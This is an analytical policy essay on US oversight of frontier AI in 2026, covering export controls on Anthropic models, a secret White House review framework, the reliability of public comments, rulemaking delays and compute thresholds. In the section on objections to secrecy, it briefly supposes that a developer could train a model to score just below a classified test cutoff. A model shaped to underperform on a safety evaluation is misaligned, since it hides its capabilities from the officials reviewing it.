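The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a few named countries, but restricted foreigners from every country. It also had to treat use of the model as a "release" of technology, although users only send prompts and receive answers, and never see the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on large numbers of those answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

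The department also relied on a statutory power to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies. Congress required the process for identifying those technologies to include a notice and comment period, so it did not mean the power to replace consultation altogether.

On June 26 the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. In CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's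 chief executive, Sam Altman, calls extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objects to "the government picking the customers".

The episode lasted 18 days, less than a normal comment period. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, a public notice would have been useless. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it was that serious, because almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Urgency also did not prevent the department from giving the company its reasons in the letter.

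### The unpublished framework

Officials spent the following weeks negotiating with developers. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, described early July talks on benchmarks, release timelines and who would get access to new models at home and abroad. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions.

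The administration finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4, although the order called for designing it with developers. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told the few firms they had invited that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it.

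On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework's text. It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner's list of unknowns included whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters for safety testing because Anthropic had worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on Fable's safeguards before launch.

### Objections and replies

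The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons, so its supporters have to defend the secrecy themselves. Their best argument is that publishing the framework might reveal something about the classified tests. A developer that knew the cutoff score could train a model to fall just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous.

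More than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. The administration had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its talks. A briefed company can plan its release date around the review and prepare its staff for the tests, while a rival that wasn't briefed has to guess.

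Supporters can reply that only a few companies build models this capable, and that the order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered. But a company might not ask to join a scheme whose terms it has never seen. Semafor reported this worry in the industry. The problem affects security as well as competition, because an unbriefed company's model could be just as dangerous.

The next objection is that developers cannot tell in advance whether their models will be covered. The government has a better answer to this objection than to the last, because a test of what a model can do measures the danger more directly than a count of training operations, and a secret threshold is harder to evade. This approach does make planning harder. A developer can estimate its total computation before a training run starts, but it cannot predict a score on a test it has never seen, so it could finish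 an expensive run before learning that the government wants to examine the model.

The lack of a public record is harder to defend. When the mine safety agency withdrew its proposal, the miners' union could point to documents that the agency had failed to address. The June order creates no legally enforceable rights, and outsiders have no text to compare with the government's conduct. Congress can demand classified briefings, but a small developer or a university laboratory cannot. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

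Defenders say a voluntary scheme needs less scrutiny because a company that dislikes the terms can refuse. That argument depends on refusal being safe, and since June every developer has known that Commerce can cut off its foreign users in one evening with a letter that gives no details. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result was a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already called the order voluntary only "in form", because of the institutions the order created.

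### What a public notice could have revealed

The order shows how much the government can safely disclose. It states that the tests concern cyberattacks, that the NSA director decides which models are covered, and that reviews can last up to 30 days, all without revealing a test. A request for information could have disclosed more without revealing one either.

| Subject | What a notice could have described or asked | What could have stayed classified |
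|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Types of cyber capability that count; whether modified versions of a reviewed model need a new review | Test tasks and passing scores |
| Review | Whom to contact, how long each step takes, whether 30 days is enough | Attack methods the reviewers use |
| Trusted partners | How the government chooses them, and how a hospital or small bank can apply | Weaknesses in a partner's systems |
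| Confidentiality | Who can handle the weights, and when the government deletes its copies | Locations and security measures |
| Foreign governments | Whether developers may share models with allied testing bodies | Intelligence shared with those allies |
| Disagreement | What happens if a company refuses a review or disputes a result | Findings about a particular model |

Several of these questions need answers from people outside the August briefing. A developer that publishes its weights cannot easily use a stage limited to trusted partners, because a leak from any partner would amount to full release. Such a developer could say whether a shorter review or remote testing would work instead. Operators of rural hospitals and local utilities, whom the order is meant to protect, could say how long they need to install security fixes. If they need 60 days, early access for a week or two would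 not help them much.

The 60-day deadline left enough time for a two- or three-week request for information while the NSA built its tests. Officials could also have published an unclassified version in August and asked for comments, much as BIS does with an interim rule. They would first have had to decide which parts needed to stay secret.

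## Whether comments give an agency reliable costs and data

If the White House had published part of its framework and asked for comments, officials would still have had to decide how far to trust the answers, because the few companies that know what training and testing cost would each gain or lose from a rule. A company that opposes compulsory testing wants officials to think tests are expensive, while one that already tests thoroughly may want them to think tests are cheap, since a rule would impose the same work on rivals that test less.

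Companies sometimes gain from regulation. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) suggests the chemical company du Pont as a possible example. It responded calmly to rules against CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, perhaps because it owned patents on promising substitutes.

### An answer that carries no information

This example uses invented numbers. An agency is considering a rule that would require every frontier developer to run a set of safety tests before releasing a model. It announces that it will adopt the rule only if developers say the tests would cost less than $20 million per model. The true cost is $5 million, which every developer knows but the agency does not. All the developers oppose the rule, and nobody will check their answers.

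If the tests cost $5 million, all developers will answer $40 million, because the truthful answer would lead to the rule, the higher one helps to block it, and lying carries no penalty. They would also answer $40 million if that were the true cost, so the agency cannot tell from their answers whether the tests cost $5 million or $40 million.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result. Suppose the agency starts out thinking that $5 million and $40 million are equally likely. After reading the comments, the probability it should give to the lower figure is:

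(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Each 0.5 is the agency's starting probability for one of the two costs, and each 1 is the chance that developers answer "$40 million" if that cost is true. The answer leaves the agency's probabilities unchanged, and ten more letters from opposed developers would not change them either. An agency that believed the letters would be worse off than one that had never asked, because it would drop a rule that passed its own test.

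If some developers favored the rule, they would report a cost below $20 million whether or not it was true. The agency would learn which companies supported the rule, but not what testing costs.

### Making answers harder to inflate

The agency can learn more from the same developers by asking for quantities and prices instead of a total, as several of the earlier model questions do. To report a total above $20 million, a developer would then have to inflate particular items.

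| Item | True cost | Inflated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, at $200 an hour | 8,000 hours: $1.6 million | 30,000 hours: $6 million |
| Computing, at $2 per chip-hour | 1.2 million chip-hours: $2.4 million | 6 million chip-hours: $12 million |
| Outside evaluators | $1 million | $4 million |
| Total | $5 million | $22 million |

Outsiders can check each of these claims. Six million chip-hours is about 8 percent of the chip time in the 60-day training run from the first section, but the true figure is under 2 percent. A university laboratory that has run similar tests on smaller models could judge which of the two figures is more plausible.

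Evaluators could give the agency invoices for tests they have already run. If an evaluator billed $1 million to test a developer's last model, and the developer estimates that testing the next one would cost $4 million, the developer would have to explain the increase. Invoices are better evidence than price quotes because evaluators would gain customers from a testing rule and might quote low prices until it passed.

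Answers from rival companies help most when the companies disagree about the rule. If an opponent and a supporter both put the cost near $6 million, the agency can be fairly confident in the figure. If their estimates are far apart, it can ask each to explain the difference. Developers can weaken this check by answering through a trade association.

Penalties for lying also help, within limits. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to an agency about a material fact, even in a voluntary comment. But if a lie saves a developer $5 million and the government catches one lie in ten, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than $50 million. Prosecutors would also need a false statement about a fact, such as how many chip-hours a company used last year, because they would struggle to prove that a company did not believe its own forecast.

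The agency could also estimate the cost of testing from evaluators' prices and use that estimate unless a developer documented a higher cost. A developer whose tests really cost $40 million would then have a reason to provide evidence. If other developers provided none, that would suggest their costs were lower, though some might be protecting trade secrets.

### How accurate past estimates were

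Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, looked for rules where a regulator had estimated the cost beforehand and someone else, usually an academic or independent analyst, had measured it later. They found 25, mostly US rules on pollution and workplace safety. They called an estimate accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range of error or, if the estimate was a single figure, within 25 percent of it.

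Regulators overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, got five about right and underestimated two. There was too little evidence to judge the other six. The journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), covers 28 rules, with 14 overestimates and three underestimates.

Exaggeration by companies doesn't explain the overestimates very well. EPA's estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. Total costs were often lower than estimated because a rule achieved less than the agency had planned. Steel companies spent far less than expected on a 1976 workplace standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. In other cases companies found cheaper methods. Meeting the limits on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, cost about a quarter of the forecast or less, partly because a better production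 process came onto the market within a year.

Harrington and colleagues also tested only the agencies' estimates, leaving out industry's because companies might have inflated them on purpose. They describe a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett that covered both. EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26 percent below to 156 percent above what companies later reported, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. That comparison used spending across whole industries, so it can't show how far companies exaggerated the cost of any one rule.

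The best-known industry overestimate is of the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150. Part of the difference came from railroad deregulation, which made low-sulfur coal cheaper to transport, and not from information the power companies had hidden.

A company can also overestimate costs in good faith. If a regulator asks what a possible rule would cost, the company's analyst may quote the price of equipment already on the market, because it isn't worth designing something cheaper for a rule that may never come. This is a particular problem with an advance notice, because companies have done the least work on compliance at that stage. In the 1970s officials expected a limit on a pesticide residue in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals.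 Once the limit was in place, farmers found ways to adapt and had to destroy only three of them.

Comments can make the bias worse. Companies complain when an agency underestimates costs, but nobody has much reason to complain when it overestimates them. Harrington and colleagues cite research on EPA's water pollution limits from 1972 to 1978. Industry wrote most of the comments on these rules, and nearly all of those on specific costs and limits. EPA loosened the limits and raised its cost estimates between a contractor's first report and the proposal, and did so again between the proposal and the final rule.

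Agency staff may propose a strict rule to draw out better cost figures. Harrington and colleagues report that officials often defend this tactic as a way to put pressure on an industry that won't reveal its costs. This is a real argument against relying on an advance notice, because a list of open questions puts much less pressure on developers. A developer facing a proposed testing rule that would delay its next release has a strong reason to show that the delay is unnecessary, and it may need internal data to do so.

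An agency could improve its later cost estimates by planning to check its first one against actual costs, as researchers have done for appliance standards. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton 2021) uses studies of 13 significant EPA rules to examine why estimated and actual costs differ. Such checks depend on good records, and *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov 2017) identifies missing data as one of the main barriers to evaluating EPA's limits on toxic air pollution. A testing rule could require developers to record their staff hours, chip time and payments to evaluators from the first year.

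### Who influences a rule before the proposal

Companies have the most reason to slant their answers when those answers are most influential, and early comments appear to be quite influential. *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development* (Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, 2009) examined 36 Transportation Department rules that began with an advance notice, using almost 500 comments and interviews with agency officials. It found that early commenters strongly influenced which issues the department took up, affected the content of later rules, and helped stop rules they did not want.

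Comments on a proposed rule seem to do less to change an agency's direction than comments at the advance notice stage. *When Will They Listen?*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for substantive changes succeeded much less often. A developer that wants to keep testing out of a rule altogether would therefore do well to make its case at the advance notice stage.

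In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied who talks to an agency during this period. They examined 90 toxic air pollution rules, each for a different industry, that EPA finalized between 1994 and 2009. Law students went through the index of each rule's file and recorded every letter, call and meeting that EPA had logged.

Before proposing a rule, EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and exchanged another 86 written communications connected with its formal requests for information. It averaged nine contacts with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. After the proposal, industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4. Of the significant changes EPA then made, 83 percent weakened the rule.

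The contact figures are more reliable than the figure for changes. EPA did not have to log early contacts, but it seems to have recorded them without favoring any group. The students had to judge whether each change weakened or strengthened a rule, and they often disagreed on some of the measures. They also could not tell important changes from trivial ones.

The imbalance does not prove that industry's data were wrong. EPA wanted the contact because it needed the information. Wagner and colleagues quote an interview in which one official said that without it the agency would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". The danger is that nobody else is present to question what companies say. In another interview, a corporate official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, based on the company's own practices, and giving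 it to EPA before the agency had really started work.

A frontier developer could easily do the same with its safety framework. A public notice would let outside experts respond but would not give them the developers' data. About half of the industry contacts in Wagner's study related to formal information requests, which the Clean Air Act lets EPA compel companies to answer. An AI agency without a similar power would have to work with whatever companies chose to send.

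### What three AI notices received

Recent federal notices on AI give some idea of the response an agency might get. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on communications policy, asked about models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) allowed 30 days for comments, which were to inform a report that President Biden had ordered. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* states that the agency received 332 comments and also consulted interested groups extensively.

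In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists steps that include measuring how long open models take to match leading closed ones and developing benchmarks for deciding when to act. That gap changes with every major release, so the government would have needed to keep measuring it whatever commenters sent. But the comments evidently did not give NTIA enough evidence to say what size of gap, or what capability, would justify a restriction.

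The White House received many more answers in early 2025, when it asked what should go into its AI Action Plan. More than 10,000 comments arrived in about five weeks from companies, trade associations, universities, state and local governments, and a large number of individuals, many of whom objected to AI companies training on copyrighted work. The request asked people which policies they wanted, so it mainly invited opinions. Some answers included figures, but these were not necessarily measurements. For example, Anthropic urged the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027. This was a target proposed by a company that would benefit from it, and a regulator could not use it to work out what a training run costs.

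The 2026 request on AI agent security from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a better test, because it was narrow and technical. NIST, the center's parent agency, encouraged people to send concrete examples and case studies from their experience with agents. But NIST also said it would post every relevant comment without redaction and told people to leave out confidential business information, which discouraged companies from sending the most revealing parts of their experience.

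In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute summary, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive comments. They report that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents instead of building a new one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) made two policy proposals, including a standard way to decide who gets access to advanced cyber capabilities.

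Anthropic (2026) sent its own letter and called the questions urgent. Frontier developers also answered together through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) explains that agents have many of the risks of the models they run on and add others. A joint letter like this shows an agency what the members agree on, but the agency can't use it to compare one developer's answer with another's.

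CAISI summarized the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage people from adopting agents, and that existing security practices need to be adapted. They wanted the government to provide guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. These informed judgments could help officials decide what to work on, but because they are not measurements, an agency could not use them to calculate how often a safeguard fails or what it costs.

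The three notices produced plenty of opinion but, judging by their published results, little measured data that would help with a rule on frontier training. This is discouraging, but it does not prove that developers would refuse to provide such data, because none of the notices requested an itemized account of staff hours, chip time and prices, and the one with the most technical questions had no confidential channel.

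### Mass and machine-written comments

A notice on frontier AI would probably attract mass campaigns, in which an organization writes a letter and thousands of people send it. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, compares the requests made in more than 1,000 of these campaigns in EPA rulemakings with EPA's replies and the rules it adopted. The conference abstract, *Lost in the Flood?*, cautions that the data are not enough to determine whether campaigns directly changed the rules.

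An agency can still learn from such letters what people think about questions of value, such as whether AI systems should design their own successors. Congress often leaves agencies to settle such questions. But even 50,000 copies of a letter objecting to the practice add no more to an estimate of testing costs than one copy does, and an agency making a rule does not have to follow the majority.

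Fake comments are harder to deal with. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the FCC's 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of them under invented names. Those comments were fairly crude, but language models can make each one different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model that wrote far less well than current ones to produce 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them.

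In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that agencies consider software that groups identical comments, and that they let people ask for the removal of comments falsely sent in their names. But software that looks for copied text will not catch comments that a model has written individually. An agency should judge a machine-written comment by whether its facts are true rather than reject it outright, since a nurse or a small business owner may have used a chatbot to describe a real problem.

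An agency can check frontier developers' cost figures even when it receives many comments, because there are few enough developers to telephone them all. The greater risk is that someone will pose as a small firm and submit believable but made-up invoices and staff figures. Officials could contact a random sample of the small firms that comment, ask for the underlying records, and give no weight to cost figures from anyone they cannot identify. People could still send their opinions anonymously.

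### What partial answers are good for

Supporters of consultation can accept most of this and still want a notice, because an agency does not always need to know the true cost. In the earlier example, the developer could raise its itemized estimate only to $22 million before the claims became hard to defend. If the agency were willing to accept costs of up to $50 million, it could adopt the rule without knowing whether the real cost was $5 million or $22 million. The agency would be wise not to announce that limit beforehand, since developers could then aim their estimates at it.

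Developers also have less to gain from exaggerating costs when they cannot stop the rule. When the Treasury consulted in 2023, the President had already decided that there would be limits on investment. If Congress required safety tests and left an agency to choose between testing during a training run and before release, a developer that doubled both cost estimates would not change which option looked cheaper. It could still exaggerate the cost of only the option it disliked, but the agency would learn which option that was and could ask why.

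Even self-interested letters can raise options that officials had not considered. Anthropic objected to the timing of BIS's quarterly reports, and OpenAI objected to their contents. Together, these objections gave BIS two options to compare, frequent reports on a few standard items or longer, less frequent ones. BIS could have asked each company what the other's version would cost.

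## Whether the extra stage takes too long

Asking each company to estimate the cost of the other's version would have required another round of letters. Opponents of advance notices say AI moves too fast for even one round before a rule is proposed.

An agency could finish the notice stage in about three months, allowing ten working days for OMB's review, 30 to 60 days for comments and a few weeks for staff to read them. A proposal can take much longer to appear, but the notice doesn't always cause the delay.

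### Two Commerce Department rules

The quicker of two recent examples is a rule on connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data with outside networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) describes all three stages of the rulemaking. BIS worried that China or Russia could use parts from their companies to collect drivers' data or control cars remotely. On March 1, 2024, it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM) with 35 questions and a list of six systems it might regulate, including automated driving and battery management.

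Most of the 57 submissions asked BIS to regulate fewer systems and give companies time to adapt. The September 26 proposal covered only two systems, the equipment that connects a car to the outside world and automated driving software. It exempted software in cars made before the 2027 model year and connection hardware in cars made before the 2030 model year. BIS published the final rule on January 16, 2025, ten and a half months after the notice.

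The slower example began with an executive order that President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American cloud servers, used them for attacks and then abandoned them. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities.

The department missed that deadline before it had asked for public comment. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, the department sent an advance notice to OMB on August 5, and OMB approved it 39 days later, on September 13. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) then gave the public 31 days to comment, eight fewer than OMB had taken to review the notice.

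After comments closed, the department took almost 22 months to send OMB a proposal. OMB's review took another 156 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) appeared on January 29, 2024.

| | Connected vehicles | Cloud customers |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | March 1, 2024 | September 24, 2021 |
| Time to comment on it | About 60 days | 31 days |
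| Comments on it | 57 | 21 |
| Proposal | September 26, 2024, after 209 days | January 29, 2024, after 857 days |
| Time to comment on the proposal | About 30 days | 91 days |
| Final rule | January 16, 2025, after another 112 days | None by March 2025 |

The vehicle comment periods are estimates based on the dates of letters from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group. The status of the cloud rule comes from *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Treasury's investment rule took about 15 months from notice to final rule, which puts it between these two cases.

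The vehicle rule moved faster even though it had a longer comment period and received more comments. One likely reason is that BIS already had much of the legal framework. A 2019 emergency order let the department ban whole classes of technology transactions, and a 2021 interim rule had named the foreign adversaries.

The cloud rule required a new system for checking customers. The department had to consider whether providers could identify foreign customers without checking American ones too, and how the checks would fit with European privacy law. Mayer Brown (2024) adds that foreign companies resell American cloud services and generally do not track who their customers are.

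Officials also had more reason to hurry with the vehicle rule. BIS called the danger urgent, citing malware that China had already placed in American infrastructure. The administration was about to change too, and BIS published the rule four days before the inauguration. But President Trump almost immediately ordered a review of the rule, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*.

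The cloud rule started under one president and passed to another, who kept the order but may have had other priorities. In October 2023, while OMB was reviewing the draft, Executive Order 14110 expanded the rule's scope by requiring the department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. That addition may have lengthened the review, but it came too late to explain the 22 months before it.

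### Studies of the delay

No study appears to have isolated the delay that an advance notice adds. The figure most often used against notices comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed Republican plans to add steps to rulemaking. Its *Unsafe Delays* (2016) links an extra stage of public notice to longer rulemakings. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) gives the averages as about two and a half years for an economically significant rule and more than four years for one with an advance notice.

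Dan Farber, the law professor who wrote the Legal Planet article, warns that these averages cannot show whether the notice caused the delay. Agencies may issue notices mainly for complicated or controversial rules, which would take longer anyway. He also estimated that OMB's formal review took only 3 to 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules, depending on the year.

The 2016 study's overall average may also be too high, because the study may have left out rules that agencies finished before listing them in the Unified Agenda. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, criticized a related Public Citizen report for this omission. But rules issued that abruptly would rarely have had an advance notice, so including them would probably widen the gap between rules with and without one.

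The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 1419, Early Participation in Regulations Act of 2019* (2019) assessed a bill that would have required agencies to issue an advance notice at least 90 days before proposing any major rule. CBO expected no significant delay to final rules. It estimated that some 70 notices a year would cost about $1 million in total, or roughly $14,000 each, and noted that agencies would need most of the same information for the proposal anyway. CBO's summary gives no reasons or data for its delay forecast, so it isn't much stronger as evidence than Public Citizen's averages.

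A better study would compare similar rules made with and without an advance notice. Appliance efficiency standards might allow this, because Congress stopped requiring the notices for them in 2007. Researchers would still have to account for other changes in those years, including court deadlines and new administrations.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

Even ten months is a long time in AI. One measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If it now doubles every four months, its growth over a rulemaking is:

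growth = 2^(months ÷ 4)

Task length would grow about 5.7-fold over ten months, roughly the time the vehicle rule took, and 128-fold over the 28 months between the cloud notice and the proposal. If a model could handle one-hour tasks when the notice came out, its successor would handle tasks of nearly six hours in the first case and more than three working weeks in the second. With a seven-month doubling time, the increases would be only 2.7-fold and 16-fold.

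This extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time, which chip shortages, pauses in training or new methods could change. It also assumes that the test tasks, which are mostly in software, represent the work a regulator cares about. And a model that completes a task half the time is not reliable at it. If task length did grow 128-fold, developers' answers about what their models can do would be badly out of date, though the danger would not necessarily have grown as much.

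Only part of that time comes from the notice, because an agency that skips it still has to make the rule. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes a study by Yackee and Yackee that found a median of 12 months and a mean of 18 from proposed to final rule. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold over those 12 months. A three-month notice beforehand would raise that to about 13-fold, which matters, but most of the growth would happen without the notice.

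### A threshold based on old answers

Suppose developers tell an agency that their largest training run used 10^26 operations. The agency wants to cover models like that one, so it sets the threshold at 10^26, and the rule takes effect two years later.

If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, after two years they will use 25 times as much computation, or 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and the threshold will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. If efficiency meanwhile improves threefold a year, a model as capable as the original will need one ninth of 10^26 operations, or one thirty-sixth if efficiency improves sixfold a year, so the threshold will not cover it.

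The table applies several possible rates to the lengths of the two Commerce cases and to this example.

| Assumed yearly rate | After 10 months | After 24 months | After 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run grows fourfold | 3.2 times larger | 16 times larger | 25 times larger |
| Largest run grows fivefold | 3.8 times larger | 25 times larger | 43 times larger |
| Efficiency improves twofold | 1/1.8 of the computation | 1/4 | 1/5 |
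| Efficiency improves threefold | 1/2.5 | 1/9 | 1/13 |
| Efficiency improves sixfold | 1/4.5 | 1/36 | 1/65 |

Both rates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training computation for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, but developers often keep their totals secret, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow the growth. Efficiency is harder to measure because it depends on the capability tested. A method that saves computation on mathematics problems may save much less on planning a cyberattack.

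The agency would therefore need to decide what the threshold is for before updating it. After two years, it would have to raise the threshold 25-fold to keep covering only the largest runs, or lower it 9- to 36-fold to keep covering models as capable as those it first covered. The two updated thresholds would differ by a factor of 225 to 900, so asking developers for a more accurate figure at the start would not help much.

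The original federal threshold also left little margin. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models in 2024 had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold of 10^26. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach the threshold in about five months.

Answers about how to define an operation, what records a company keeps and when it pauses a run to test stay useful for longer than answers about thresholds. In 2021, cloud companies told the Commerce Department that they had no uniform set of customer data but normally required an email address and a payment method. The department could still use an answer like that in 2024. For thresholds, an agency would do better to ask how quickly the figures are changing and use the answers to design a method for updating the number.

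### Ways to shorten the stage

One way supporters of consultation propose to reduce the delay is for staff to start drafting while comments arrive. This can save at most the length of the comment period, which was 31 of the 857 days between notice and proposal in the cloud case. In the vehicle case, it could have saved up to about 60 of 209 days. Staff could safely use that time to draft the legal authority, the filing procedure and the sections on confidentiality. Drafting the threshold as well could make them favor a design before they had read the comments.

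Limiting the comment period to 30 days would have saved BIS about a month on the vehicle rule and almost nothing on the cloud rule. Among more than 360 major rules examined in a Regulatory Review article, those with longer comment periods generally took longer to finish. As with Public Citizen's averages, this may be because agencies allow more time for difficult rules. BIS accepted four late comments on its vehicle proposal. An agency with a short deadline could do the same for outsiders who needed longer, without holding up its work.

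The agency could also keep the docket, the public file of comments, open after the deadline. The cloud notice and proposal shared a docket number, but the department warned in the 2021 notice that it might not consider late comments. In that notice, it also didn't ask about AI training, which became part of the rule two years later. An open docket would have let people raise the subject in between.

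Companies have little reason to send new figures to a docket with no deadline, and any they sent would answer old questions. A draft report for ACUS (2011) suggests refreshing an old record with existing tools such as supplemental notices. For AI training, an agency could leave the docket open and publish a short list of new questions every six months, with two weeks to answer. This would work only if staff had time to read the answers while drafting the rule.

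Even a threshold based on last week's data soon becomes outdated, a problem that regular reviews would address but a faster notice would not. But if the agency had to propose each change and took the median 12 months to finalize it, the largest training runs would have grown fivefold before the new threshold took effect.

*Legal Considerations* describes how US export controls once defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to count as supercomputers, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A review should therefore cover the measure as well as the limit, and if the statute let the agency change only the limit, the agency might not be able to switch to a better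 measure.

The 2024 cloud proposal had a quicker method. It defined a large AI model in general terms and left the exact technical conditions to a separate determination, which the Commerce Secretary would update as "necessary and appropriate". Congress could give an agency explicit power to do this for frontier training. The agency could also put a formula in the rule, such as one tenth of the largest run reported in the previous year. That would keep up with the frontier, but it would need compulsory reports and would still miss smaller models that had become just as capable.

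Supporters also argue that a notice saves time later by preventing mistakes. Suppose the notice takes three months, and an agency that makes a serious mistake in its proposal loses nine months publishing another. On average, the notice saves time only if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 33 percentage points, say from 50 percent to below 17 percent. If the mistake would lead a court to strike down the rule and delay the agency by two years, the notice saves time if it lowers the chance by more than 12.5 percentage points.

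The vehicle rule gives this argument some support. BIS settled which systems to regulate before the proposal, then finished the rule in 112 days, less than a third of the median that Yackee and Yackee found. But officials were also hurrying to finish before the inauguration. The notice also did not prevent every problem, since commenters on the proposal objected that its definitions did not fit commercial vehicles well, and BIS left buses and similar vehicles for a separate rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* shows a rule on medium- and heavy-duty vehicles among BIS's plans for 2025.

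## Whether consultations lead to rules

The connected-vehicles notice led to a final rule in under a year, but other notices have produced much less, or nothing. Sometimes an agency learns from the answers that it should not regulate. Other times officials lose interest, a new administration takes over, or the agency never had the legal power to act. Outsiders can struggle for years to tell these reasons apart. The cases below are well known partly because of how they turned out, so they help explain why notices stall but not how often they do.

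### Commerce's 2018 list of emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control their export. BIS published an advance notice on November 19 that year, listing 14 broad categories from biotechnology to hypersonics. Its AI category covered most of the field at the time, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, language processing and AI chips.

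BIS was not proposing to control all of this. It asked how to define an emerging technology, what criteria would show that one mattered to national security, and where officials could learn about new ones. It also asked how far each technology had developed in the United States and abroad, how controls would affect American leadership, and how mature a technology should be before the government restricted it.

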